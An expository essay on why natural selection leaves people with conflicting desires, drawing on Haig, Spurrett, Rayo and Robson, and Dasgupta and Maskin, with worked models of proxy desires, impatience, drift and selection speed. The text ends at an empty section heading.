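# Why evolution produces conflicting desires

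## What an evolved mind was expected to be, and what internal conflict means

Internal conflict is a general term for a person's desires, choices or mental parts working against one another. Ordinary cases are small. In *Beyond Resistance*, a paper on self-control, Wenzel et al. (2026) give the example of a student who wants to go out with friends but also needs to rest before an exam. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) studied such moments as they happened. They had 205 adults wear beepers for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desire to learn how often people want something, how much the desire conflicts with their other goals, and how often they resist it.

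*Intrapersonal conflict*, by the evolutionary biologist David Haig (2006), starts from the psychologist William James, who sorted decisions into five types. James noted that most decisions take no effort, but in the fifth type, the person keeps both alternatives in view to the end and feels the loss of one while choosing the other. He compared this to driving a thorn into one's own flesh.

Internal conflict ought to look strange to an evolutionary biologist. In a passage that the philosopher David Spurrett examines at length in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, Haig reasoned that if natural selection had made the mind a "fitness maximizing computer", it would calculate the expected utility of each alternative (the worth of every possible outcome times its probability, added up) and choose the highest. Some choices would take longer to calculate than others, but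 that does not seem to be what people complain of when they find a choice hard. Four years before writing that passage, Haig (2002) noted in *Genomic Imprinting* that a difficult decision can consume a whole day's energy when the person would have been better off settling it either way. This is strangest when the options are nearly equal, since choosing at random would then lose almost nothing.

An economist writing on Econlib (2005) asked why people feel love and anger, or lust and guilt, at nearly the same time, when a single scale from strong dislike to strong liking would seem more productive.

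### Fitness, adaptation and desire

In natural selection, heritable variants become more common because their bearers leave more descendants. Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or gene to later generations. Since relatives carry copies of the same genes, biologists often use inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Haig illustrates this with an old story about the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who supposedly said he would die to save more than two drowning brothers or more than eight drowning cousins. A gene in Haldane has a one in two chance of being in a given brother, so dying to rescue three brothers would save one and a half copies on average and lose one. The chance for a cousin is one in eight, so he would have to rescue at least nine cousins to save more copies than he lost.

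An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments. Sterelny and Griffiths stress in *Sex and Death* (1999) that an account of an adaptation must explain why the trait persisted as well as how it first arose. For example, explaining why feathers are so common requires considering their later use in flight as well as their earlier use in regulating body heat. An adaptation fits its ancestral environment, the set of past conditions that shaped it, weighted by their effect on selection. Different adaptations in the same species can have different ancestral environments. In humans, the ability of some adults to digest milk spread among herding peoples within roughly the last ten thousand years, while colour vision goes back to much older primates.

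Desires can be adaptations too. The biologist G. C. Williams, in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, held that adaptations have only one ultimate goal, the maximal perpetuation of the genes responsible for them. That is a claim about why the traits exist, and it does not mean that anyone wants their genes to spread. People mostly have proxy desires, which are desires for things, such as sweet food, that were associated with fitness in the past but are not themselves fitness. A desire for sweet food probably benefited people who ate ripe fruit whenever they found it, but it may not benefit someone with a supermarket nearby. Biologists call such a difference between present and ancestral conditions a mismatch when it makes an adaptation misfire.

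One ultimate goal can therefore give rise to many desires. Food, safety, sleep, company and sex all correlated with fitness, and nobody can pursue all of them at once. This is consistent with evolutionary theory. Haig's puzzle is why people find it hard to choose which desire to act on.

The image of the computer also combines two claims that Spurrett separates. The first is that behaviour should track the fitness of the whole organism. The second is that the brain calculates a value for each option and compares the results. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects an animal's survival and reproduction, often make only the first claim. They convert the advantages and disadvantages of a behaviour into fitness, or in practice into something they can measure, such as calories gained per hour, and leave open how the animal manages to choose well. So a creature might behave much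 as a fitness maximizer would without calculating values at all. The further claim that orderly choice requires a common currency, a single scale on which a mind compares the value of unlike options, is disputed.

### Three meanings of internal conflict

Spurrett discusses three biologists, Hamilton, Trivers and Haig, who write of civil wars, factions and divided selves. He observes that they do not all mean quite the same thing. The term "internal conflict" is used for at least three different conditions.

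Motive competition is the mildest form of internal conflict, in which a person has two desires at once that would lead to different acts. For example, a student may want to join friends who are waiting but also want to study for an exam the next morning.

Inconsistent choice means choices that no single stable ranking of the options could produce. Suppose a woman chooses between pairs of desserts on three similar evenings. She takes cake over fruit, then fruit over cheese, then cheese over cake. Any ranking with cake above fruit and fruit above cheese must also have cake above cheese, so her three choices cannot all come from one ranking. (If she learned on the third evening that the cake was stale, the options have changed and there is no inconsistency.)

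Opposed sub-agents are parts of one mind that have different goals and act against each other. *The modular mind and psychiatry* cites an early example from Plato's *Phaedrus*, which pictures reason as a charioteer struggling with two horses, one disciplined and one driven by base desires. Spurrett says a mind literally contains opposed sub-agents only if its parts have incompatible preferences about what the whole person does and some means of acting on those preferences. Thaler and Shefrin's economic model explicitly describes two opposed sub-agents, a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer".

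Motives can compete strongly without making choices inconsistent, and choices can be inconsistent without the mind containing several agents. The student may badly want the evening out, stay in before every exam, and regret it each time. Her choices still fit one ranking, in which rest comes above company when an exam is close.

Inconsistent choice also doesn't show that there are opposed sub-agents. Many psychologists think that people choose partly by habit and partly by planning, which is slower and takes more effort. Whether planning starts in time to stop a habitual act can be a matter of luck. A man whose firm has moved drives to the old office on Monday and the new one on Tuesday. His choices are inconsistent, even though he wanted to get to work on both days and no part of him wanted to go to the old office. *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* makes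 a similar argument about people whose preferences change over time: one person faces different rewards and punishments on two occasions, and counting two agents is needless metaphysics. The paper also denies that interests within a person could have their own utility functions, which would rule out opposed sub-agents in principle. Spurrett, by contrast, thinks that at least some versions of the idea are coherent and that whether they are true is an empirical question.

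Regular behaviour doesn't rule out internal conflict either. Two sub-agents of steady strength might settle their conflict the same way every time, which would look perfectly regular to an observer.

Even processes that oppose each other can serve the same goal. Many animals sense temperature with separate receptors for too hot and too cold. The animal has a single interest in staying within a range, and it has two detectors because it can leave that range in two ways. Spurrett remarks that it would be a mistake to suppose that one part of the animal wants to freeze while another wants to boil.

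Trade-offs cause the same confusion more often. *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) describes them as ubiquitous in mental life. The standard example is speed against accuracy. But a creature can trade one goal against another without choosing inconsistently or having opposed sub-agents. Suppose a bird values a feeding place at *F* − *kD*, where *F* is the food there, *D* the danger, and *k* the amount of food that makes up for one unit of danger. A rich bush has 10 units of food and 4 of danger, and a poor bush has 6 and 1. With *k* = 1, the rich bush scores 6 and the poor one 5, so the bird feeds at the rich bush. With *k* = 2, the scores are 2 and 4, so it feeds at the poor one. As long as *k* stays fixed, each place has a single score and the scores rank all the places in one order, so the bird's choices cannot form a cycle.

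If *k* varied for no reason connected with the bird's condition, the bird's choices would become inconsistent, even though there would still be only one chooser. (A starving bird that accepts more danger is not inconsistent in this way, because food is now worth more to it.) Opposed sub-agents would require, for example, a part of the bird that sought only food and could push *k* down while another part pushed it back up. Consistency doesn't guarantee fitness either, since a bird whose *k* was fixed far too low would consistently accept too much danger and be caught by a hawk.

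The felt struggle that James described does not clearly belong in any of the three places. Spurrett sets the feeling aside altogether, on the grounds that people may not be able to detect all their internal conflicts by introspection and that introspection is a doubtful guide to what goes on beneath the level of the person. That seems a reasonable precaution, but Haig's puzzle began with the feeling, and an account of inconsistent choice might be entirely right and still not explain it.

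### Haig's three explanations

Haig suggests three explanations for inner conflict, and more than one of them could be true.

Some of the conflict may be only apparent. Haig asks whether the sense of effort might simply measure how complex a problem is to compute, and if so, a hard choice would resemble a hard chess position, which can exhaust a player who wants nothing except to win. This probably covers a good many cases. It fits James's fifth type less well, because there, on the passage that Haig quotes, a person may feel that the evidence is all in and that reason has balanced the books, and the effort comes anyway. (The person could of course be wrong about having finished the sum.)

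Other conflict may come from what Haig calls "constraints on the perfection of adaptation". Dawkins lists six such constraints in *Constraints on Perfection*. Spurrett takes Haig to mean constraints that include trade-offs with other design goals and diminishing returns. Past some point, further improving how a creature decides does it more harm than good. Haig named several more constraints in a Cambridge lecture in January 2005, which an audience member wrote up in Azara Blog's *Genomic Conflict and the Divided Self* (2005). Natural selection is retrospective, so organisms have adapted to the past and not to the present. Selection can only work with the genetic variation available. Weak selective forces also have little influence, because random environmental variation swamps them.

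In the lecture, Haig also suggested that instinct, culture and reason may each supply a workable answer to the same problem, leaving the person to choose among answers valued in different currencies. His example was infidelity, where a person must weigh possible extra offspring against the chance that a partner finds out. Such a choice can be hard even if instinct, culture and reason agree about ends and have each served fitness well enough, because there is no exchange rate between them.

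Finally, some of the conflict may be real, in Haig's words a "disagreement over ultimate ends between different agents that contribute to mental activity". This possibility interests him most and took up most of the lecture, because his research concerns genes that behave differently depending on which parent they came from. It is also the only one of his explanations that requires opposed sub-agents. In 2002, when Haig suggested that there might be a political argument within the mind, he added that he was "getting very speculative".

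Researchers have since given four main answers to the puzzle. The first is that desires evolved separately, each in response to a problem in past environments, and selection never acted strongly against the clashes between them. Livnat and Pippenger (2006) argue instead, in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, that under natural physiological limits the best possible decision system can include conflicting agents, even when the system has a single purpose. Haig, like Hamilton and Trivers before him, traces some of the conflict to genes in the same body that benefit from different outcomes. The fourth answer is that selection does favour a unified chooser, which compares unlike options on a common scale and turns competing motives into consistent choices.

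## Separate desires for separate ancestral problems

The first of the four answers treats internal conflict as a by-product of the way desires evolved. The first half of the argument explains how desires that used to agree could come to clash. It has four premises:

1. Selection is retrospective, so people's desires fit present conditions only as far as these resemble past ones.
2. Selection shaped each desire separately, in response to a problem that kept recurring, such as finding food, staying safe or finding a mate.
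3. The results are proxy desires, and none of them is a desire for fitness itself.
4. Two proxy desires can recommend the same act under one set of conditions and opposite acts under another.

People whose conditions have changed may have conflicting desires, even though each desire still works as it did when it evolved.

This claim is about competition between motives. It leaves open whether people also choose inconsistently, and it does not involve opposed sub-agents. It also does not imply that ancestral life was free of such conflict. A hungry forager who found meat with a lion beside it also wanted both to eat and to get away. The second half of the argument has to explain why selection did not equip people to resolve conflicts between their desires well.

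### Past selection and present desires

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) give the fullest defence of the first premise in *The Past Explains the Present*, one of the founding papers of evolutionary psychology. They argue that people receive their genes at conception, so the conditions they meet afterwards had no part in selecting those genes. Selection today will affect the adaptations of later generations, but it cannot have produced the ones that people already have. They conclude that the explanation of present adaptations lies entirely in the past, from one generation ago back through the history of life.

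When a behaviour does raise fitness today, they think that needs explaining. Unless it is a coincidence, past selection must have built an adaptation that produces the behaviour, and present conditions must resemble past ones in the ways that adaptation depends on.

They were criticising researchers who showed that a behaviour maximizes fitness now and took this to be its Darwinian explanation. They blame the mistake partly on the language of purpose. Biologists speak of organisms "striving" for fitness, and some psychological mechanisms really do seek goals, as when an animal drinks until it has restored its water balance. Because natural selection also looks a little like goal-seeking, it is easy to confuse the two and suppose that organisms seek what selection favours. Evolutionary psychologists often say instead that organisms execute adaptations and do not pursue fitness, so a man eating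 sweets is not making a failed attempt to have more grandchildren.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that even when people reason about situations that none of their ancestors met, they have to sort each situation into a familiar kind before making plans about it, and that selection shaped these kinds. On their account, emotions do much of the sorting, because each emotion puts the whole organism into a mode that suited one recurring type of situation. This suggests that desires could conflict when a situation resembles more than one type. A job interview has something in common with both an attack and a courtship, so a candidate may want to run away and to be admired at the same time.

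Their point about causes seems right, but it isn't enough to support the argument. If present conditions matched past ones in every relevant respect, the first premise would still be true, but no new conflict would follow from it. The premise also doesn't show that selection produced many separate desires instead of one.

### Why people do not want descendants alone

In the essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why evolution produced brains that would invent condoms. A mind that cared only about inclusive fitness would have no use for them. He rejects the common answer that a creature without a separate desire for food would starve, because a creature that wanted offspring and knew it had to eat to have them would eat. He concedes that a creature with only this desire and enough knowledge is possible in principle.

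His own explanation is historical. For millions of years before any of our ancestors could reason about distant consequences, animals learned from rewards, and a reward had to come soon after the behaviour that earned it. No animal could work out that fat eaten in autumn would keep it alive through the winter, so that it could mate in spring and have young in summer, but animals could learn which foods tasted good and where to find them. When hominids began to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. Rebuilding the mind around one explicit goal would have meant changing many parts at once, which a programmer can do but selection cannot. He calls the result "a thousand shards of desire".

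Prehistoric humans also lacked the knowledge to maximize their inclusive fitness deliberately. Yudkowsky points out that nobody had a concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and that biologists came to understand the main causes of reproductive success much more recently than that.

The essay offers no data, and its claim that adding planning to old rewards was easier than starting again is a judgement about engineering. The brain's anatomy fits this claim reasonably well. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) notes that the brain's reward centres lie in evolutionarily old structures, while deliberate decisions depend on the frontal lobes, which became much larger in humans more recently.

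Robson is an economist, and he also has an answer that does not depend on this history. Suppose that an animal could observe how many offspring each way of living produced and choose accordingly. It would still make mistakes, because one individual has very few offspring and so has very little evidence. (The evidence also comes late, since an animal that learns from its grown offspring that it chose the wrong diet has already eaten it for years.)

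*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) compares learning which option is better with inheriting a preference for it. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. A learner who does not know this tries each option once, then commits to the one that gave more offspring, or picks at random if they tie. The learner commits to B, the worse option, one time in three, while an individual with an inherited preference for A never does. After the trial, the learner averages 14/9 offspring and the individual with the preference averages 15/9. Over ten generations, this difference would make the lineage with the preference about twice as large as the learner's.

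An inherited desire therefore lets one individual benefit from the experience of many ancestors. Robson compares this to a chess program that cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks a few moves ahead and scores the position by the pieces that remain. The score for a bishop reflects how much a bishop usually adds to the chance of winning, and could come from an analysis of thousands of complete games. A bishop is only a means to winning, as food is only a means to having offspring, but the program plays better if it scores bishops as valuable in themselves.

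### How strong a desire should be

If desires carry information from the past, their strength should depend on how much information they carry. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, model this with an employer and an employee. The employer is "Nature", their metaphor for the long-run result of selection. Nature sets what the employee will want and has information about whatever stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The employee is the individual, who can see current conditions, such as where the prey is and how strong it looks. Good choices need both kinds of information.

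There are several ways to combine information from the past with what individuals can see for themselves. People could be born with all the information from the past, in which case a desire for offspring alone would be enough. Rayo and Robson dismiss this as unrealistic. Nobody is born knowing that the compatibility of their immune system with their partner's affects their children, though people with compatible immune systems do seem to smell better to one another. Selection could also have attached the right response to every possible situation, which would have made people automatons. The remaining way is to build the information from the past into what people like and let them use what they see to pursue it.

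In their simplest example, a person chooses an amount *x* of something, and fitness *y* falls with the square of the distance between *x* and the right amount, which nobody knows exactly. The ancestral record suggests the amount *s*, and the person's own observations suggest *t*. Let λ be the reliability of the ancestral record as a share of the total reliability of the two. The best choice is then the weighted average λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*, and a person will make that choice if they maximize the expected value of

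*U* = *y* − [λ/(1 − λ)] (*x* − *s*)².

The second term is an inherited liking for amounts close to *s*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *x* is a daily amount of fat, that *s* is 10 and *t* is 4, and that the ancestral record is three times as reliable as the person's own observations, so that λ is 0.75. The best choice is then 8.5. A person who wanted only offspring and relied only on her own observations would eat 4. Adding the liking, with a weight of 3 in the formula, raises this to 8.5, even though she doesn't know why she likes fat. If λ were 0.25, the weight would be one third and she would eat 5.5. Fat matters equally to fitness in both cases, but the liking is weaker in the second because her own observations are the better guide.

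The strength of a desire therefore need not match what its object contributes to fitness. In the abstract of a later version (2013), Rayo and Robson say that the strength depends on how ignorant the individual is about the object's significance. They give the example of hikers crossing Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where the two main dangers are polar bears and rivers. Hikers worry more about bears. A bear is more dangerous per encounter, but hikers meet so many more rivers that rivers are the greater danger overall. A strong inherited fear of large carnivores does little harm because people rarely have a good reason to approach one. But hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, and they can judge the crossing better by looking at it than by relying on an inherited fear.

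This helps to explain why people find some of their desires out of proportion. It also shows how a desire can outlast its usefulness. If the woman in the example moves to a place where the right amount of fat really is 4, she will go on eating 8.5 because she still has the same liking for it. Rayo and Robson make a similar point about contraception and suggest that the mechanism may no longer be the best one in modern conditions. Samuelson and Swinkels, in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), give an example from another species. Moths seem to value flying towards light, presumably because this used to bring them into contact with other moths and they cannot assess the benefit of that contact.

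But the person in the model maximizes one utility function with several terms, so although the model explains competing motives, it gives no reason to expect inconsistent choices. Rayo and Robson also concede that selection might have produced the same behaviour more directly, and that the route it took may have been "harmless phylogenetic happenstance", an accident of ancestry that did not disadvantage hunter-gatherers.

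### Two desires that used to agree

To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose that a woman's ancestors lived in small camps and had separate desires for company and rest. Both desires raised fitness, since people who kept together were safer and people who slept were healthier. On 98 evenings out of 100, both desires drew them back to camp at dusk, because everyone else was there and it was the only safe place to sleep. On the other two evenings, a neighbouring camp held a feast, so the desire for company drew them to the feast while the desire for rest drew them back to their own camp.

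The woman has inherited both desires at their old strength, but she lives alone in a city, and her friends are in a bar across town from her flat. On 60 evenings out of 100, she wants both to go out for company and to stay in and sleep. These conflicts are thirty times as common as they were in the camp, because people there had company and slept in the same place.

The two desires can conflict even if company and rest are both still good for her. This makes conflict different from the more familiar kind of mismatch, in which a single desire stops serving fitness. A man who loved sugar and wanted nothing else would ruin his health without any inner struggle. Conflict requires two desires that favor different actions, whether or not both still serve fitness.

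The example also exposes a weakness in the argument, because changed conditions can remove conflicts between desires as well as create them. The forager with the lion was torn between hunger and fear, but a supermarket customer is not. So the four premises give us reason to expect *different* conflicts in a new environment, but *more* conflicts only if ancestral desires agreed unusually often. Direct tests of mismatch are needed to show whether people have more conflict in unfamiliar environments.

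### Impatience and changes of mind

The same argument may apply to one desire at two times. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin imagine a person choosing in February between seven hours of an unpleasant task, such as preparing a tax return, on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that most people would choose April 1. As that day approached, many would change their minds and accept the extra hour to put the task off.

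This reversal happens only if a two-week delay reduces how much a task counts by more when the task is near, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting. If the delay always made a task count for 10 per cent less, eight hours on April 15 would count as 7.2 hours on April 1, and seven hours on April 1 would be the better choice in both February and late March. If the delay always took off 20 per cent, the eight hours would count as 6.4, and putting the task off would be better at both times.

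Dasgupta and Maskin argue in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005) that this pattern could have been the best response to ordinary choices in the past. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later. Either bush may ripen early, and crows may arrive at any moment and eat everything.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the raspberries are worth 8 units and due on day 5, and the blackberries are worth 10 and due on day 10. Each bush has an 8 per cent chance of ripening on any given day before its due date, and the risk from crows reduces the value of waiting by about 10 per cent a day. At the start, the raspberries are worth about 5.4 units to the bird and the blackberries about 5.8, so it should watch the blackberries. If nothing has ripened after four days, the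 raspberries are worth about 7.3 and the blackberries about 6.9, so it should switch. Much of the blackberries' appeal was the chance that they would ripen early, and some of that chance has gone. The raspberries have also lost some of their chance of ripening early, but this hardly matters because they are due the next day.

The bird's change of mind is consistent, because four days without ripe fruit have changed what the two bushes are worth, and the bird now gains by switching. At the start, it would have had no reason to prevent itself from switching later.

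Now put both bushes under a net that keeps the crows out, and let the fruit ripen exactly when it is due. Waiting for the blackberries brings 10 units instead of 8, and switching is a mistake. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that an animal can judge how large a reward is and roughly when it will come, but not the exact pattern of uncertainty around that date. Its urges therefore suit the average pattern that its ancestors met. Under the net the bird still feels the urge to switch, and this time the urge leads to a real inconsistency. (In their own version only the ripening times become certain. Removing the crows keeps the arithmetic simple.)

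Dasgupta and Maskin compare the model with a simplified account of experiments on pigeons. A pigeon pecked one key for a small reward soon or another for a larger reward later, and could change its choice partway through. Pecking a third key removed the option to change. Few pigeons used the third key much at first. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched from the larger reward to the smaller one in the early rounds. The model predicts this if the birds had an urge that suited uncertain delays and gradually learned that the delays in the experiment were fixed. Dasgupta and Maskin admit that this leaves a puzzle about why the urge doesn't go away once a bird has learned that it is misleading. They suggest that the urge may be physiologically difficult to turn off, or that learning to block it works well enough.

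The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who ran some of the early pigeon experiments, wrote in *Motivation must be Momentary* (2006) that conflict between short- and long-range interests was probably never important for nonhuman animals outside the laboratory. We would expect this if the urge causes trouble only in unusual choices.

In *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes Towards Risk*, the economist Netzer (2008) derives a similar conflict from a model of pleasure. The pleasure from an outcome should rise most steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes are harmful. This makes sense if a creature can distinguish only a limited number of levels of pleasure, just as someone who could put only twenty marks on a thermometer would crowd them around the temperatures that matter most. Pleasures that help with frequent short-term choices may then be a poor guide to choices about the distant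 future. Netzer uses the model to explain why short-run and long-run interests can conflict and make a person's choices inconsistent over time. Unlike Dasgupta and Maskin's result, his does not depend on uncertainty about when rewards will arrive.

Neither model settles why people are impatient. Robson reports that simple biological models tend to produce consistent preferences over time unless they include some systematic error, so the result depends heavily on the model's details. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that their result can fail under other patterns of uncertainty, and that some species may not show such reversals. Another explanation doesn't require evolved impatience. In the experiments in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, people who were unsure which option was best treated different delays as more alike than they were, which can produce much the same pattern.

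### Can anyone know what past environments were like?

Some biologists have thought the whole approach untestable. Tooby and Cosmides quote Austin Hughes, who wrote in 1987 that appealing to past advantages was "very weak methodologically" and that biologists should explain behaviour by what it contributes to inclusive fitness now. They reply that what a behaviour contributes now comes too late to have caused it. This is correct, but it does not fully meet the objection, because even if the cause of a desire must lie in the past, it may be impossible to find out what it was.

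Researchers risk arguing in a circle if they infer from people's love of sugar that sugar was once scarce, and then explain the love of sugar by the scarcity. To avoid this, they need evidence about the past that does not come from the desire itself, such as ancient bones and tools, or the habits of living foragers and other primates. Refined sugar, electric light and reliable contraception are clearly recent, but it is much less certain how large ancestral groups were or how often people met strangers.

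The argument about conflict doesn't require a complete picture of the past. It depends only on whether two things, such as company and a place to sleep, went together more often than they do now, and for many pairs of desires there may be enough evidence to tell. The models of impatience can also be tested. Dasgupta and Maskin propose examining the choices that particular species actually face, and it would count against their model if animals with the right kind of uncertain food supply did not switch. The objection does rule out inventing an ancestral problem for each desire and treating the story as evidence.

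### Would one desire and a capacity to learn have been enough?

The second premise faces a different objection, that selection may have given people one general goal and left them to learn the rest. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whom Tooby and Cosmides also quote, suggested in 1988 that varied social behaviour could come from applying one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, in different circumstances.

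The arguments about small samples and missing knowledge are a good reply if the one goal is offspring. Learning works when feedback is plentiful. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. They gave up some food at first to find out which source was better, and came within 5 per cent of the best possible result. But they were learning from food, which came often and they already wanted. A bird that had to learn from how many of its chicks survived would have learned almost nothing in the same time.

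Animals also seem to learn some things more easily than others. Rayo and Robson cite experiments in which monkeys quickly learned to fear snakes after watching another monkey behave fearfully near one. Teaching them to fear flowers in the same way was much harder. So even when an animal has to learn what to fear, its evolutionary past may have affected what it learns easily.

A weaker form of the objection is more persuasive. Dunbar thought that all humans might share only a handful of traits, corresponding to needs such as warmth, food and procreation. A creature that found only these things rewarding would get feedback often enough to learn a great deal, and it could come to want money or reputation by discovering what they bring. The arguments above show that a desire for offspring alone would have served our ancestors badly, but they do not rule out such a creature or show that selection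 built a separate desire for every ancestral problem. How many desires it built is part of a long dispute over modules, which are partly independent components of a mind that each have their own job. But two desires are enough for conflict, and even Dunbar's short list has three.

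## Why natural selection leaves conflicts in place

Some conflicts between desires, such as the forager's hunger and fear near the lion, are as old as the desires themselves. Selection has had a very long time to remove these conflicts, but often it has not.

Selection acts on the reproductive results of what people do. It therefore removes a conflict only if the conflict reduces fitness enough, lasts for enough generations, and could be reduced by a genetic variant that mutation is likely to produce. If a man agonises for ten minutes and then does what he would have done anyway, selection can act only on the loss of those ten minutes.

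A forum post, *Evolved Bayesians will be biased*, makes the same point about errors. It describes creatures that use one procedure to estimate what the world is like and another to decide what to do. Their decisions could be perfect in the ancestral environment even if both procedures were inaccurate. Suppose a creature overestimates every danger by a fifth but gives danger only five-sixths of the weight it should when deciding. The two errors cancel, so the creature decides correctly and selection doesn't correct either error.

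### When a conflict costs too little

Suppose a new genetic variant reduces a conflict. Its selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportional fitness advantage it gives. If *s* is 0.01, people with the variant leave 1 per cent more offspring on average than people without it. But the variant also becomes more or less common by chance, because some carriers die in accidents and others happen to have large families. Geneticists call this drift. It is stronger in small populations, and they measure it by the effective population size, *Ne*, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift.

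Drift alone tends to eliminate a variant or spread it to everyone over a period of roughly 2*Ne* generations. Over that period, the effect of selection adds up to about 2*Ne* × *s*. If this product is well below 1, luck mostly decides what happens. Hence the rule of thumb that drift dominates when *s* is below about 1/(2*Ne*). For *Ne* = 10,000, a figure that geneticists often use for ancestral humans, the threshold is 0.00005. (The change from one regime to the other is gradual, and some textbooks put the line at half this value.)

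Suppose that two desires clash on 1 per cent of days, and that a clash reduces that day's contribution to fitness by 0.1 per cent. A variant that abolished the clash would have an *s* of 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001, which is a fifth of the threshold. By the standard formula for the fate of a new variant, it would have about 6.1 chances in 100,000 of spreading to the whole population. A variant with no effect has 5 chances in 100,000, and one that lowers fitness by the same amount has about 4.1. Selection favours the better variant, but so slightly that the population could easily end up with the worse one.

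Neuroscientists often credit natural selection for the efficiency of neural codes, the patterns of activity with which nerve cells represent information. In *Evolution as Explanation*, Kim (2022) objects that evolution also includes random forces, which can produce inefficiencies, so an explanation that mentions selection alone is incomplete.

Dawkins gives two reasons to be careful with this kind of argument. First, biochemists who discuss "neutral" mutations usually mean changes to a protein that do not affect how it works. These changes don't affect the body or behaviour, so they don't show that visible traits are neutral. Second, a visible trait could still make no difference to fitness, but people are bad at guessing which ones do. Someone once confidently asserted that it could not matter to a snail whether its shell had one band or two, and Cain, Sheppard and their colleagues went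 on to study the selection pressures that maintain the banding. The figure of 0.1 per cent for a clash between desires is also a guess, and a figure ten times as large would put *s* at twice the threshold.

The coefficient also measures a genetic variant's whole effect on fitness, and one variant can affect many conflicts. If a single genetic change abolished a hundred clashes like the one in the example, its *s* would be 0.001, twenty times the threshold, and its chance of spreading would be about 200 in 100,000. The small effect of each clash on fitness therefore explains why selection never resolved each one separately much better than it explains why selection never improved the way people settle clashes in general.

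Weak selection also explains some conflicts better than others. There is little selection for choosing correctly between nearly equal options, but selection against long delays could be stronger. A person who lost one day in a thousand to the kind of exhausting decision that Haig described might lose up to 0.1 per cent of fitness, well above the threshold for effective selection. The real loss was probably smaller, since a forager can worry about a decision while gathering roots, but weak selection does not obviously explain long deliberation over trivial choices.

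### How long selection takes

Even a useful variant takes time to spread. Each generation, the ratio of its copies to copies of the alternative grows by a factor of about 1 + *s*. In a population of *N* people, each with two copies of the gene, the ratio starts at about 1 to 2*N* and has to reach about 2*N* to 1. This takes about (2/*s*) ln(2*N*) generations, where ln is the natural logarithm.

*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an online essay on Read the Sequences, calculates that a variant with a 1 per cent advantage would need 2,763 generations to spread through a million people, its estimate of the human population in hunter-gatherer times. The essay uses *N* in place of 2*N*; with 2*N*, the figure is about 2,900.

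The formula assumes that the population mates freely and stays the same size, that the advantage never changes, and that each copy of the variant adds the same amount to fitness. It also assumes that the variant survives its first few generations, when it has very few bearers. Most do not. The essay gives the chance of survival as 2*s*, so a variant with a 3 per cent advantage, which is large for a mutation, disappears 94 times out of 100. It adds that a population of a million might then wait a hundred generations for the same mutation to happen again. (The 2*s* rule holds only well above the drift threshold. For the variant in the last example it would give 2 chances in 100,000, which is fewer than a variant with no effect has by luck.)

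Farming began about 11,000 years ago, which is roughly 400 generations. The table shows how far a new variant would spread in that time in a population of 10,000, if it started as a single copy and wasn't lost early on.

| Advantage *s* | Generations to spread | Years, at 28 per generation | Share of gene copies after 400 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19,800 | 555,000 | less than 0.01% |
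| 0.01 | 1,980 | 55,000 | about 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 396 | 11,000 | over 99.9% |

Only the variant with a 5 per cent advantage has had time to spread. A new variant with a 1 per cent advantage would still be rare, even though that advantage is far above the drift threshold.

Lactase persistence shows that selection can be fast enough. Infants make lactase, an enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, but most people gradually stop making it after early childhood. Variants that keep the lactase gene switched on in adults spread in several herding populations. Estimates of their advantage vary from about 1 per cent to more than 10. With a 5 per cent advantage, a new variant could make up half the gene pool after about 200 generations, or 5,500 years. The change was also easy, because everyone already had the gene and the mutations only had to stop it from switching off. Different mutations did this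 in Europe and in East Africa. Nobody knows of a similarly simple mutation that would resolve a conflict between two desires.

The result depends heavily on how common the variant was at the start. Dawkins cites the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's calculation that an advantage of 1 in 1,000 would take an initially rare mutation to fixation, the point where everyone has it, in only a few thousand generations. The table gives nearly 20,000. Much of the difference probably comes from where the count begins and ends, since going from 5 per cent of the gene pool to 95 per cent takes about 5,900 generations. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage that made up 1 per cent of the gene pool when farming began would make up about 35 per cent now. Many genes have small effects on temperament, and people already differ in them, so selection could have acted without new mutations. Breeders have changed the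 temperament of domestic animals in far fewer than 400 generations, although they select much more strongly than most environments do.

The woman who lived alone in a city had clashing desires for company and rest on 60 evenings out of 100, compared with 2 in the ancestral camp. If each clash reduces the day's fitness by 0.1 per cent, as before, a variant that abolished the clash would have had an *s* of 0.00002 in the camp, below the threshold. In the city its *s* is 0.0006, twelve times the threshold, so selection would favour it, but it would still take about 33,000 generations to spread.

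Almost any trait that looks like a mistake can be excused by saying that selection has not had time to correct it. Dawkins discusses gannets, which normally lay one egg but can raise two chicks when an experimenter adds a second egg. The ornithologist David Lack suggested that laying one egg evolved when food was scarcer and that the birds had not had time to change. Dawkins accepts that Lack thought of this only after the fact, but finds it plausible and testable. This kind of explanation can account for a conflict between desires only if the conflict is new. Hunger and fear have pulled animals in opposite directions for hundreds of millions of years, so if that conflict persists, the reason must be how much it reduces fitness or the lack of a better variant.

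### Tinkering with what already exists

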